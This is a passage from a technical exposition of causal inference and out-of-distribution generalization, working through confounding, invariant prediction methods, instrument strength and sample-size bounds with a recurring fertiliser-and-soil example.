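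The same happens with any single hidden cause, because (d_corr + 1)/ℓ is then at least 1. A random direction in one dimension can only be positive or negative. Soil, for example, either raises yields or lowers them, so a rule correlated with soil cannot be at right angles to its effect.

In the direct case V is zero, because no hidden source affects yield, and the bound is 0.2. The bound therefore differs between the direct and confounded cases, but the survey does not contain V. Janzing notes that ℓ, d_corr and b are also unobserved, so the theorem's value "will mostly consist in qualitative insights". In *Generalization Bounds for Causal Regression*, Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2024) instead bound the error using how much the chance of receiving a treatment varies across the population. They show that one can use data to bound that variation.

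In the preprint, Janzing asks readers who cite the analogy with overfitting "not to quote it without also mentioning the strong assumptions". In the published version, he warns that the analogies "need not apply to other confounding scenarios", and that stronger penalties will not "solve any of the hard problems in causal inference".

### Can a model that fits its data perfectly be a good causal model?

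Large neural networks can fit their training data perfectly and still predict well. Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues examined whether such models can also get causal effects right in *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning* (2022). They study linear regression with hidden confounding, in the limit where the numbers of input variables and examples grow in proportion. When many sets of coefficients fit the data equally well, their perfect-fit method picks the set with the smallest sum of squares.

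They focus mostly on the case where the true effects and the confounding error are unrelated, which in high dimensions puts them almost at right angles. In this case, whenever there is confounding, some positive penalty gives a lower causal error than the perfect fit. The best penalty for causal learning is also larger than the best one for prediction, as Janzing had conjectured. The perfect fit can have a lower causal error than a model that sets every effect to zero only if ζ is below 0.5.

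With far more examples than inputs, the best penalty for prediction goes to zero, while the best causal penalty is

λ = ζ / (1 − ζ).

This equals 0.25 for ζ = 0.2, 1 for ζ = 0.5 and 4 for ζ = 0.8. In the two-input example, ζ is 0.5, so λ = 1 was the best choice.

A stronger penalty can make the causal estimate worse if the true effects and the confounding error are related. Vankadara and colleagues define ζ more generally, so that it is negative when confounding hides part of the true effect. Shrinking an estimate that is already too low moves it further from the truth, so the best penalty for estimating the effect is then smaller than the best one for prediction. It can be zero, or negative, in which case it enlarges the coefficients. The Malian farm data may be an example, because a simple analysis missed most of nitrogen's effect.

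At the other extreme, if ζ is 1 or more, the best penalty is infinite, which means ignoring the data. This is hard to use in the farm survey, where a regression of yield on fertiliser gives a coefficient of 0.6 in both the direct and the confounded case. In the direct case ζ is 0 and a large survey needs no penalty, but in the confounded case ζ is 1 and the penalty should be infinite. A compromise that halves the coefficient to 0.3 is wrong by 0.3 either way, the same error as ignoring the survey and always answering 0.3.

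These formulas assume uncorrelated inputs with equal variances, a condition that also makes it impossible to estimate ζ from the coefficients. Vankadara and colleagues say their proofs can be extended to unequal variances but leave that to future work.

### When a penalty protects the confounding

Ridge helps in Janzing's model because confounding does the most damage in low-variance directions. Nava, Bühlmann and Sigrist (2026), in *Spectrally Deconfounded Gradient Boosting*, study the opposite situation, dense confounding, where a few hidden causes each affect many inputs. In genetics, for example, shared ancestry affects many genetic markers at once. Such hidden causes make the inputs vary together, so the confounding is in high-variance directions, which ridge shrinks least.

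Suppose one hidden factor with variance 1 adds its value to each of 100 inputs, and each input also has independent noise of variance 1. The direction that all the inputs share has variance 101, and every other direction has variance 1. Ridge regression with λ = 1 keeps 101/102, or 99%, of the coefficient in the shared direction, where all the confounding is. It keeps only half of the true effects in the other directions.

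*Spectral deconfounding* reduces the error from confounding by shrinking the high-variance directions of the data before fitting. *Spectral Deconfounding via Perturbed Sparse Linear Models* (2018) combines this step with lasso, on the assumption that only a few inputs have true effects. Nava and colleagues extend the approach to boosting, which builds a prediction rule from many small corrections. Their transformation slows learning in the high-variance directions, but the method still learns the confounding if it runs long enough, so it also has to stop early. Limiting capacity helps here only when combined with a correct assumption about where the confounding is.

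*Shrinkage priors for Bayesian Substitute Confounders* (Raykov, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of choosing a penalty in a simulation with 400 examples and 80 inputs, 30 of which shared a hidden confounder. Least squares had a causal error of about 35, and ridge with a penalty chosen by cross-validation did no better. When the researchers used the true effects to choose the ridge penalty, the error fell to between 0.8 and 7.2, depending on how far the true effects lay along the confounded direction. Adding a penalty on that direction, which they estimated from correlations among the inputs, brought the error below 0.4.

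Nobody analysing real data could choose penalties this way, because it requires knowing the true effects. When Raykov and colleagues chose the direction-specific penalty by cross-validation instead, the error was again about 35. The confounded direction helps predict the outcome, so cross-validation does not lead to a heavy penalty on it.

### Using interventions to choose the penalty

If interventions are possible, their results can guide the choice of penalty. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, did this with linear probes, which are regressions that predict some quantity from a neural network's internal activity. A probe can predict the quantity well from activity that has no influence on the network's output. To test for this, they changed the activity along the direction each probe had found and checked whether the output changed as it should.

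One of their networks was a small transformer that predicts sequences of symbols. The researchers fitted the probes to every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, weighted by its probability, so there was no sampling error for a penalty to correct. The probe without a penalty had a lower prediction error than the ridge probe (0.00009 versus 0.004) but a higher error under intervention (0.21 versus 0.002), because changing the activity along the unpenalized probe's direction had almost no effect on the output.

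The other network was Llama-2-7B, a language model, and the quantity was a person's year of birth. Interventions using the probe without a penalty left an error of 13.7, the same as with no intervention, while a ridge penalty reduced it to 7.1. In both networks, a moderate penalty gave the best results under intervention, although any penalty made predictions on the fitted data worse.

The explanation resembles Janzing's. Least squares gives large weights to low-variance directions that are slightly correlated with the target, and ridge suppresses them. However, the probes do not test his model of hidden sources, and Emneby and colleagues prove only that least squares is prone to this failure, not that ridge finds the directions the network uses. They also used interventions to choose λ, because prediction error does not reliably identify the best value. On held-out data, ridge had a lower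 error than the probe without a penalty in Llama-2-7B (0.28 compared with 0.38), but a higher error in the small transformer. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) instead sets its penalty strength by cross-validation on data from two different environments.

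## Can data from several environments tell the two apart?

A second passive survey can separate the direct case from the confounded case if farmers in the second region match fertiliser to soil differently. Each region is an *environment*, a setting with its own data distribution. If fertiliser raises yields directly, it should predict yield equally well wherever that mechanism operates, but if the pattern comes from soil, the pattern should vary with the link between soil and fertiliser.

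Suppose half the plots in the second region are again rich, but farmers there fertilise rich plots with probability 0.6 and poor plots with probability 0.4. In the confounded case, 60% of the fertilised plots are rich, so a fertilised plot has a high yield with probability 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.575.

| Chance of a high yield | First region, both cases | Second region, direct case | Second region, confounded case |
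|---|---|---|---|
| Fertilised plots | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.575 |
| Unfertilised plots | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.425 |

The rule "fertiliser means high yield" is therefore wrong 20% of the time there in the direct case and 42.5% of the time in the confounded case, and 146 plots are enough to tell these apart with 95% confidence. But if farmers have the same habits in both regions, the figures are 0.8 and 0.2 everywhere in both cases, so even surveying a thousand such regions would not tell the two cases apart.

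The comparison also depends on an assumption about what stays the same between regions. A pattern may change because of effect modification instead of confounding, and an unchanged pattern does not prove a direct effect. Suppose farmers in both regions fertilise every rich plot and no poor ones, and yield depends only on soil, with a high yield having probability 0.8 on rich plots and 0.2 on poor ones. If 70% of the second region's plots are rich, then 70% are fertilised, and the probabilities of a high yield with and without fertiliser are still 0.8 and 0.2. The surveys would look the same if fertiliser worked and farmers in the second region used more of it, so the two-point argument applies again. To rule this out, the analyst has to know that the regions differ in something that affects yield only through fertiliser, such as its price.

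### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the idea into a statistical method for finding the direct causes of an outcome among the recorded variables. It has three steps:

1. For every subset of the variables, including the empty set, test whether the relation between the subset and the outcome is the same in all environments.
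2. Report the variables that belong to every subset that passes.
3. For the size of each effect, calculate a confidence interval from each passing subset and report all the values that these intervals cover.

One version of the test fits a single linear regression to the combined data, then checks whether the regression's errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.

If the test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, then with probability at least 95% every reported variable is a direct cause. This is because the set of true direct causes passes the test at least 95% of the time, and whenever it passes, no variable outside it can belong to every passing subset. The analyst doesn't have to know what differs between the environments, but the differences must not alter the outcome's mechanism or act on a hidden confounder, as happened in the example with 70%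 rich soil.

The method is conservative and often reports nothing. With a single environment, the empty set always passes, so the method never reports anything. The empty set also passes for the two regions in the table, even in the direct case, because half the plots in each region have high yields.

The method can give a positive answer only if overall fertiliser use differs between the regions. Suppose farmers in the second region fertilise 70% of their plots. In the direct case, the share of high yields there rises to 62%, so the empty set fails and the method correctly reports fertiliser. In the confounded case, farmers might reach 70% by fertilising rich plots with probability 0.9 and poor ones with probability 0.5. The probability of a high yield is then about 0.61 with fertiliser and 0.25 without, so fertiliser fails the test. The overall share of high yields stays at 50%, so the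 empty set passes and the method reports nothing.

Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with experiments in which biologists disabled yeast genes one at a time. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied much more in these experiments than in ordinary cells, which rules out the empty set. Given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant, so the second gene is a plausible cause. The method reports it only if every other passing subset also contains it. The number of subsets to check doubles with each additional variable and exceeds a billion at 30 variables.

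### Invariant risk minimisation

A photograph comes with no short list of candidate causes, and no single pixel causes the label, so in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed learning the features themselves. In their model, a representation Φ turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. Training looks for the Φ and w with the lowest total error across environments, on the condition that w is the best possible classifier for those features in each environment separately. On the confounded farm, fertiliser fails this condition because the best prediction for a fertilised plot is 0.8 in one region and 0.575 in the other.

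Checking the condition for a single Φ means finding the best classifier in every environment, which is too slow to repeat throughout training. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at 1 and minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ],

where Rₑ is the error in environment e. The slope measures whether making all the predictions slightly larger or smaller would reduce the error there. If it would, the classifier is not the best one for that environment, and λ controls how heavily this counts.

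In the farm example, +1 stands for fertiliser or a high yield, and −1 for no fertiliser or a low yield. The model predicts c times the fertiliser value, and its loss is the squared error. If r is the average product of fertiliser and yield, the slope is 2c(c − r). In the confounded case, r is 0.6 in the first region and 0.15 in the second, so only c = 0 makes both slopes zero. With equal data from both regions, ordinary training gives c = 0.375, and adding the penalty with λ = 10 reduces it to 0.06. In the direct case, r is 0.6 in both regions, so c = 0.6 has no penalty and the model keeps using fertiliser to predict yield.

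*Against All Likelihood* (2026) defends the same principle for language models. Someone could fill a model's training text with "The capital of France is Berlin", but we recognise a statement as true because it holds across different channels of information. To apply this in training, a developer would need to know which channel each text came from.

*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) explains that the original method has a guarantee for linear models. If both parts of the model are linear and the training environments are diverse enough, a predictor that is invariant across them is also invariant across all the environments the theory covers. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) shows that even with a linear model, the method can fail unless there are more training environments than features that vary with the environment. With non-linear models, it can fail unless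 the training environments nearly cover the ones where the model will be used later.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) finds a separate fault in IRMv1, which can miss the intended invariance and do worse than ordinary training. Its penalty tests only whether rescaling the predictions would help, which is a weaker condition than the original. An example in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) has two features, each +1 or −1. The stable feature matches the outcome 90% of the time in every environment. The unstable one matches it 89% of the time in one environment and 60% in the other.

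With squared error, the invariant predictor is 0.8 times the stable feature, and its error is 0.36 in both environments. But the slopes that IRMv1 penalizes are also zero for 0.625 times the stable feature plus 0.331 times the unstable one. This predictor's errors of 0.24 and 0.43 average 0.34, so it scores better under IRMv1. In a new environment where the unstable feature matches the outcome only 10% of the time, its error is 0.76, compared with 0.36 for the invariant predictor. More training environments would not reveal the problem, because this predictor's slope is zero however often the unstable feature matches the outcome.

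*Risk extrapolation*, a related method, penalises differences in error between environments instead of slopes, so it would penalise the gap between 0.24 and 0.43. Zhao lists failures that can affect all such methods, including too few environments, labels that group the data in unhelpful ways, and features that are invariant only because they carry no information. These methods also need the confounded pattern to vary during training, as *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) stresses for text classifiers.

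### How many environments are enough?

We can use VC theory to answer this question if we treat each environment as one example. *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations* (Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai, 2022) studies n variables and an outcome linked by linear equations. Each environment may change any of the equations except the outcome's. Training and future environments are drawn independently from the same distribution.

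Each way of selecting and weighting the variables defines a rule that labels an environment 1 if the selection is approximately invariant there and 0 if not. If a selection passes in every training environment, its rule fits all the training examples, and the classic bound limits how often it will fail on new ones. Parulekar and colleagues show that the VC dimension of this class of rules grows no faster than n⁴. About n⁴/δ′ training environments are therefore enough to ensure that, with high probability over the training draws, every selection that passed in all of them has at most a δ′ chance of failing in a new environment.

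For 10 variables and δ′ = 5%, n⁴/δ′ is 200,000, and the number of environments required is that figure times an unspecified constant. No agency could survey that many farming regions. If the environments differ only because someone fixes the values of the same k variables, k⁴ replaces n⁴, and with two such variables the figure drops from 200,000 to 320.

Unlike the earlier bounds for a single changed distribution, this one covers most members of a family of distributions. But future environments must come from the same source as the training ones, just as future plots had to in the original VC bound. If farmers favour rich soil in every region the agency could have drawn, the guarantee does not cover what happens after a subsidy for poor land.

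No finite number of environments can guarantee invariance in *every* new one without further assumptions, and Parulekar and colleagues give two counterexamples. One has the equations

X₂ = X₁ + noise, X₃ = aX₁ + bX₂ + noise, outcome = X₂ + X₃ + noise.

A regression of the outcome on X₁ alone has slope 1 + a + b. If a = −b in every training environment, the two routes from X₁ to X₃ cancel and the slope is always 1. X₁ then passes, although it is not a direct cause. In a new environment with a = 1 and b = 0, the slope is 2. (The paper names X₂ as the variable that passes, but its slope is 1 + a/2 + b, which still varies with b when a = −b.)

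The other counterexample is a set of identical environments, such as two regions with the same farming habits. An ordinary regression is invariant across them, but this doesn't show that it would hold in a different environment.

A third example shows why a guarantee for most new environments is so much easier to obtain than one for all of them. A chain of 21 variables ends in the outcome, and the first variable is always 1. In each environment, every later variable copies its predecessor with probability one half and is otherwise set to 0. If even one is set to 0, the outcome no longer depends on the first variable, so the relation between the two is the same in all such environments. Only about one environment in a million has every variable copying its predecessor. A learner will probably never see that environment in training, but it will almost never encounter it afterwards either.

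In a simulation with seven variables and 3 to 20 training environments, most selections of variables that passed in training also passed in most of 100 new environments. Fewer passed when the new environments came from a different distribution. An ordinary regression on all the variables almost always failed.

### How different must the environments be?

Invariant methods help on benchmarks only some of the time, and Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, attribute part of this to environments that are too similar. They measure *environment diversity* by γ. For each unstable feature, they take its average given the stable features and find how much this average differs between environments. γ summarises the largest of these differences. If the survey recorded soil, then on the confounded farm soil would be the stable feature and fertiliser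 the unstable one. Average fertiliser use on rich plots is 0.9 in one region and 0.6 in the other, and on poor plots it is 0.1 and 0.4. Both differences are 0.3, so γ is 0.3.

The main results concern d normally distributed features. The outcome depends on k stable dimensions in the same way in every environment. Each remaining dimension is a multiple of the outcome plus noise, and the multiples can differ between environments. If the multiples are the same in every environment, γ is zero and no amount of data can identify the stable dimensions.

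If the multiples do differ, the critical number of examples per environment is

n* ∝ k(d − k) / (|E|γ²),

where |E| is the number of environments. Below half of n*, every method has a worst-case error that stays above a fixed constant. Above twice n*, the best method's average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Halving the diversity quadruples n*, so a few very different environments can be worth more than many similar ones. If farmers in the second region fertilised rich plots with probability 0.75 and poor ones with probability 0.25, γ would fall from 0.3 to 0.15. The formula would then ask for four times as many plots per region, though it is only a rough guide for yes-or-no variables.

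The formula also assumes that the environments differ along every unstable direction. A large γ doesn't guarantee this, because γ could be large for one feature while others barely change. Covering every unstable direction takes at least d − k + 1 environments, or 17 if 4 of 20 dimensions are stable. Zhou and colleagues note that fewer can be enough when the changes have a simpler structure, and their simulations used only four by default. When γ was raised from 0.1 to 0.6, the share of stable features that a method correctly picked rose from 20% to 100%.

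Even with diverse environments, finding the stable features may take too long. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with two environments and one stable direction, where checking every candidate direction succeeds with a moderate number of examples. No fast algorithm can do the same if it is computationally hard to find a few variables, hidden among many, whose weighted sum predicts the outcome. Zhou and colleagues assume that this search is hard and do not claim that its hardness follows from better-known conjectures.

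Their construction takes such a search problem and adds one unstable feature, which is easy to detect because its correlation with the outcome changes between environments. Finding the predictive variables is the hard part, and it would be just as hard with a single environment. The theorem therefore shows that invariant learning can be as hard as this search, but not that confounding makes the search harder.

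### Is the causal predictor always the best one?

A predictor based only on causes is the safest choice if anything might change, but another may be more accurate if the changes are limited. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this by comparing predictors on their worst error over a set of possible interventions. The predictor with the smallest worst-case error is the *minimax* solution.

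In the confounded case, fertiliser has no effect, so the causal predictor predicts a 0.5 chance of a high yield for every plot. The table shows its average squared error alongside that of two predictors that use fertiliser as a sign of rich soil.

| Predicted chance (fertilised, unfertilised) | First region | Second region | Coin toss | Subsidy for poor land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.160 | 0.295 | 0.340 | 0.520 |
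| 0.575, 0.425 | 0.211 | 0.244 | 0.256 | 0.301 |
| 0.5, 0.5 (causal) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

If only the first two regions are possible, the middle predictor has the smallest worst-case error, 0.244, which makes it the minimax solution. If the coin toss is also possible, the causal predictor has the smallest worst-case error. Christiansen and colleagues prove more generally that the causal predictor is a minimax solution whenever the set of possible interventions includes at least one that removes the confounding. For linear models, it is the only minimax solution if the interventions can push the inputs arbitrarily far in every direction.

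A non-causal predictor has an advantage only under some sets of interventions. The middle predictor, if chosen for the first two regions, would do worse than the causal one after the subsidy. Using the causal predictor also requires assumptions, because the analyst has to identify it first. Even a correct estimate of the effect at doses up to 100 kg per hectare does not determine the effect at 200 kg without an assumption about the shape of the response.

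Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, propose deciding separately for each environment whether to use a non-causal feature. Such a feature helps when it stands in for an unrecorded cause, as fertiliser does for soil in the grain buyer's forecasts. In their main example, the outcome is C₁ + C₂ + noise, where C₁ is unrecorded, and a third variable, X = C₁ − C₂ + noise, carries information about C₁. If all the independent terms have variance 1, the best predictor from C₂ alone has an expected squared error of 2, and adding X reduces it to 1.5. If a later change adds noise with variance v to X, the error of the predictor that uses X becomes 1.5 + v/4, which is worse than leaving X out once v exceeds 2.

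This kind of damage can be detected without outcome data, because the extra noise increases the variance of X. The method fits one predictor for each candidate set of features, using the combined training data. It then learns from the training environments how the best choice of predictor depends on the means, variances and correlations of the features. In a new environment, it calculates these statistics from unlabeled data and uses them to select a predictor.

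Zuo and Wang also prove that no rule based on unlabeled features can choose correctly both when C₁ gets noisier and when X does. The two changes affect the distribution of the recorded features in exactly the same way, but extra noise in C₁ makes X more useful and extra noise in X makes it less useful. The farm is an extreme case, since half the plots have fertiliser in each of the four situations in the table.

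In a test on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., each of 730 days was an environment and the inputs were four weather variables. The adaptive method had an average squared error of 33.8, compared with 35.1 for ordinary least squares. Invariant causal prediction had an error of 47.4 because it selected no variables and therefore predicted the same number of rentals every time. A more flexible method that adjusted all its coefficients to each day's weather had the lowest error, 30.4. In simulations, though, this flexible method did worse than feature selection when the changes in new environments were much larger than those in training.

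### Does robustness require a causal model?

If an agent makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes, a causal model can be worked out from its decisions. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They measure decisions by *regret*, the difference between the best achievable average payoff and the agent's own. For almost all decision problems of a certain kind, if an agent has zero regret under a large family of changes, its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that influences its payoff. If the regret is small but not zero, the choices determine an approximate model, with errors roughly proportional to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find a low-regret policy for each change.

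The proof uses the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a grain buyer can pay in advance for a plot's crop, gaining one unit if the yield is high and losing one if it is low. An agency fertilises every plot, and then hail ruins a random fraction q of them. The buyer knows all this but knows nothing about any individual plot. In the direct case, the chance of a high yield is 0.8 × (1 − q), so buying is best until q reaches 0.375. In the confounded case, the chance is 0.5 × (1 − q), so declining is best if there is any hail. Anyone who watches the buyer's decisions as q varies can therefore work out P(high yield | do(fertiliser)), even if the buyer never states it.

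The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent's decision must not affect the payoff by changing the environment. A buyer whose payments lead farmers to use more fertiliser would break this condition.
- The best decision must depend on the probabilities in the environment, since otherwise one fixed choice would always be right.
- The agent must do well under all *local interventions*, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value, such as a constant or its opposite, and under all random mixtures of them. These include interventions on variables that the agent cannot see.
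- The agent knows which change has occurred. This makes its task easier, so an agent that copes with unknown changes also falls under the theorem.

Richens and Everitt expect that the first condition can be relaxed. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a follow-up in which, according to its title, the result holds "even under mediation", meaning when decisions do affect the environment. The planning paper works in the opposite direction, starting from a causal model and treating each distribution shift as an intervention on it. Its agent tracks which shift has probably occurred.

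In the theorem, "learn" means that the agent's policy contains the same information as a causal model, so an observer could reconstruct the model with enough queries. The agent need not store a graph or reason with it. The theorem does not get around the two-point argument. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify, so it cannot become robust in this sense from such data.

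Doing well under a few changes implies much less. A buyer who pays for every fertilised plot and no others has zero regret in both surveyed regions, whether or not fertiliser works, because at least 57.5% of the fertilised plots in each region have high yields. After the subsidy for poor land, the same policy would still be best in the direct case, but in the confounded case four out of five purchases would lose money.

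## How many samples does a causal question need?

Recording soil or assigning fertiliser by coin toss makes the fertiliser's effect identifiable, which means only that we could determine it with unlimited data. An agency with a fixed budget also needs to know how many plots to survey. Wei, Jha and Page (2026) adapt the framework behind the VC bound to this question in *PAC-Causal Learnability*.

A class of causal models takes the place of the hypothesis class. Each model determines both the distribution of the observed data and the answer to the causal question, such as the effect of fertiliser on yield. The learner receives n independent examples from one of the models, without knowing which, and estimates the answer. A sample size is sufficient for a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ if some method comes within ε of the right answer with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever model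 in the class is true. The problem is *PAC-causal learnable* if a sufficient sample size exists for every ε and δ.

For a causal question, the tolerance ε is the allowed error in the estimated effect, not the allowed rate of wrong predictions. The researcher's causal assumptions determine which models belong to the class.

### Identification strength

Two causal models are hard to tell apart if they produce similar data. Wei and colleagues measure how similar the data are using the *squared Hellinger distance*. To calculate it, we multiply the probabilities of each possible observation under the two models, take the square root, add up the results and subtract the sum from 1. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same observation. For a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, it is 1 − (√(0.5 × 0.8) + √(0.5 × 0.2)) ≈ 0.051.

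This measure is convenient because each toss multiplies the sum of square roots by 0.949. After 100 tosses the sum is 0.949¹⁰⁰, or about 0.005, so the two coins are easy to distinguish.

The *identification strength* S(ε) is the smallest squared Hellinger distance between any two models in the class whose causal answers differ by more than ε. (If the smallest value is only approached, S(ε) is the limit.) A low S(ε) means that the class contains two models with clearly different answers and almost the same data. For δ up to 1/8 and S(2ε) between 0 and 1/2, every method needs

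n ≳ log(1/δ) / S(2ε)

examples, where ≳ means "at least some fixed constant times". The proof applies the two-point argument to pairs of models whose answers are more than 2ε apart. If S(2ε) is 0, no finite sample is enough.

A second result gives a sample size that is sufficient. It has two conditions:

n ≥ C · (target complexity + log(1/δ)) / S(ε), and L · rₙ ≤ c · √S(ε),

where C and c are fixed constants. The *target complexity* is the logarithm of the number of candidates needed to approximate every distribution that the possible answers could produce, with everything else held fixed. It is small when the answer is a single number, such as an average effect, and larger when the answer is a function, such as the effect for each level of soil carbon.

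The second condition concerns *nuisance* quantities, which a researcher needs to estimate only to get the answer. One example is the chance that farmers fertilise a plot with a given soil. The error in estimating these quantities from n examples is rₙ, and L measures how much such an error distorts the predicted distribution of the data.

The proof describes a method that meets the bound. It estimates the nuisance quantities from half the data, makes a finite list of candidate answers, and tests the candidates in pairs on the other half. Any candidate that loses no test is close enough to the truth. Only the dependence on S has a matching lower bound, so Wei and colleagues leave open whether the target and nuisance terms are unavoidable.

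### The farm with and without a soil record

If the survey does not record soil, the direct and confounded cases produce identical data. Their effects differ by 0.6, so S(2ε) is 0 for every ε below 0.3, and no survey is large enough to tell the two cases apart.

Adding a soil column raises the squared distance between the two cases to 0.168. If these were the only two possibilities, 17 plots would be enough to choose correctly with 95% probability. The constants in the lower-bound proof give a minimum of 3 plots.

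A researcher seldom has only two possibilities to choose between. Wei and colleagues consider a wider class in which the effect may differ with the recorded characteristics, yields are normally distributed around their expected values, and no unrecorded variable confounds the comparison. The important quantity is then *overlap*, which is how often plots with the same characteristics receive different treatments. If α is the smallest chance of either treatment for any kind of plot, identification strength is proportional to α(1 − α)ε², up to constants that depend on the noise and on how large the effects and average yields can be.

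In the confounded farm records, 10% of poor plots have fertiliser and 10% of rich plots lack it, so α is 0.1 and the strength is proportional to 0.09ε². Under coin-toss assignment, α is 0.5 and the strength is proportional to 0.25ε², so the confounded records need roughly 2.8 times as many plots.

The ratio is the same for the standard estimate on the invented farm, which compares fertilised and unfertilised plots within each soil type and averages the two differences. In the confounded case, a 95% margin of ±0.05 takes about 1,870 surveyed plots or 670 plots assigned by coin toss. The survey's precision depends mostly on the roughly 93 rich, unfertilised plots and 93 poor, fertilised plots among the 1,870. A coin-toss trial that did not record soil would need about 1,540 plots, still fewer than the survey.

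If farmers fertilise 99% of rich plots and 1% of poor ones, the survey would need to cover about 17,000 plots. If they fertilise every rich plot and no poor ones, α is 0 and no sample is enough, even if the survey records soil. In a class of farms that allows any α above 0, the effect is identified on every farm, but no single sample size is enough for all of them. Researchers can estimate α for a particular data set by counting the fertilised plots on each kind of soil. Wei and colleagues leave bounds that could be estimated from the data to future work.

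Unlike α, the choice of class can't be checked this way. Suppose a researcher assumes that nothing confounds fertiliser and yield, and so does not record soil. The class then has positive strength, and about 980 plots would give an estimate of 0.6 ± 0.05. In the confounded case, the survey would give the same estimate and margin, although the true effect is 0. The formula gives the right sample size for the assumed class, but in the confounded case the farm does not belong to that class.

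### Weak instruments

An *instrument* is a variable that affects the treatment, is unrelated to the hidden confounders, and affects the outcome only through the treatment. For example, an agency might hand out discount vouchers for fertiliser by lottery. If fertiliser has the same effect on every plot, we can find that effect without measuring soil by dividing the vouchers' effect on yield by their effect on fertiliser use. If vouchers raise the share of fertilised plots by 10 percentage points and the share of high-yield plots by 6, the effect of fertiliser is 0.06/0.10 = 0.6.

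The division becomes a problem when the vouchers hardly change fertiliser use. In the confounded case, a lottery over 10,000 plots, half of them with vouchers, measures the change in yields with a standard error of about 0.01. If vouchers raise fertiliser use by 10 points, the standard error of the estimated effect is 0.01/0.10 = 0.1. If they raise it by 1 point, a standard error of 0.1 requires a million plots, and if they raise it by a tenth of a point, it requires 100 million.

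Wei and colleagues use this weakness to separate identification from learnability. In their example, the instrument Z, treatment X and outcome Y satisfy

X = πZ + U, Y = βX + W,

where β is the effect, π is the strength of the instrument, and the hidden terms U and W may be correlated. Whenever π is not 0, β is identified, and the usual estimate converges to it as the sample grows.

The proof that no sample size works for every π uses two models, with effects β of, say, +0.5 and −0.5. In each, the hidden term W contains −βU, which cancels the part of the treatment's effect that comes from U. The outcome is then βπZ plus independent noise. The two models differ only in the average outcome for a given Z, by πZ, and this difference approaches 0 as π does.

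With π = 0.01 and 1,000 examples, the total variation distance between the two data distributions is at most 0.16. Any method then has at least a 42% chance of missing the true effect by 0.5 or more in one of the models. More data would help for this π, but with an even weaker instrument, the larger sample would also be too small.

Requiring a minimum instrument strength, π₀, solves the problem. If π is at least π₀, identification strength is proportional to π₀²ε², so halving π₀ quadruples the required sample. This minimum is an extra assumption, but the first-stage relationship between instrument and treatment can be observed in the data.

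Having many instruments adds a different cost. Studies of pretrial detention, for instance, use the assignment of cases to many different judges, and genetic studies may use many gene variants. The researcher must first learn how each of the k instruments affects the treatment, which is a nuisance problem. Wei and colleagues' general theorem gives a sample size that grows like k/(π₀²ε²). A method designed for instruments does better, with

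n ≲ k + √(k·log(1/δ)) / (π₀²ε) + log(1/δ) / (π₀²ε²).

To keep first-stage noise out of the second stage, the method splits the data into parts and predicts the treatment in each part using only the other parts. For 100 instruments, with π₀ and ε both 0.1 and δ at 5%, the general formula gives about 1.1 million samples and the specialised one about 47,000, ignoring unspecified constants that may differ between them. The last term is unavoidable, but the authors don't claim that the dependence on k is also unavoidable.

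### Comparing people with themselves

Some study designs remove the nuisance quantities altogether. In a *self-controlled case series*, a common design in vaccine safety, each person serves as their own comparison. Researchers look only at people who had a certain medical event and check whether it happened in a risk period after vaccination or at some other time.

Let w be the share of a person's observation time that falls in the risk period, and suppose vaccination multiplies the event rate by e^β during that period. If the person had exactly one event, the chance that it fell in the risk period is

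w·e^β / (1 − w + w·e^β).

With w = 0.1, this is 10% if the vaccine has no effect and 18% if it doubles the rate. The person's normal event rate cancels out of the formula, so it does not matter whether frail people are more likely to be vaccinated.

Wei and colleagues prove that the number of cases needed to estimate β is proportional to

log(1/δ) / (E[w(1 − w)] · ε²),

with matching upper and lower bounds if β lies in a known range. The average of w(1 − w) plays the part that α(1 − α) plays on the farm. It is 0.09 if everyone spends a tenth of the time at risk, and it would be 0.25 if they spent half. Older sample-size formulas for this design grow in the same way, but they rely on large-sample approximations for a particular test. The new lower bound applies to every method.

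A farm version would compare seasons with and without fertiliser on the same plot, where the soil stays much the same. Such comparisons remove only confounders that do not change over time. If farmers buy fertiliser when they expect good rain, rainfall still confounds the comparison. The medical design also assumes that having the event does not affect whether someone is vaccinated later.

### Can assumptions about yields replace the soil record?

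Researchers can sometimes identify an effect despite hidden confounding by restricting the possible distributions of the outcome. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for identifying the average effect. The condition is that any two candidate explanations with different average outcomes must also differ in something researchers can observe, either the distribution of the recorded characteristics or how often each outcome occurs among the treated (or the untreated).

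The original farm survey fails this test. In the direct case, 80% of all plots would have high yields with fertiliser, and farmers fertilise half of them. In the confounded case, 50% would have high yields with fertiliser, and farmers fertilise 80% of those. In both cases, 40% of all plots are fertilised and have high yields, and the survey records only this combined share.

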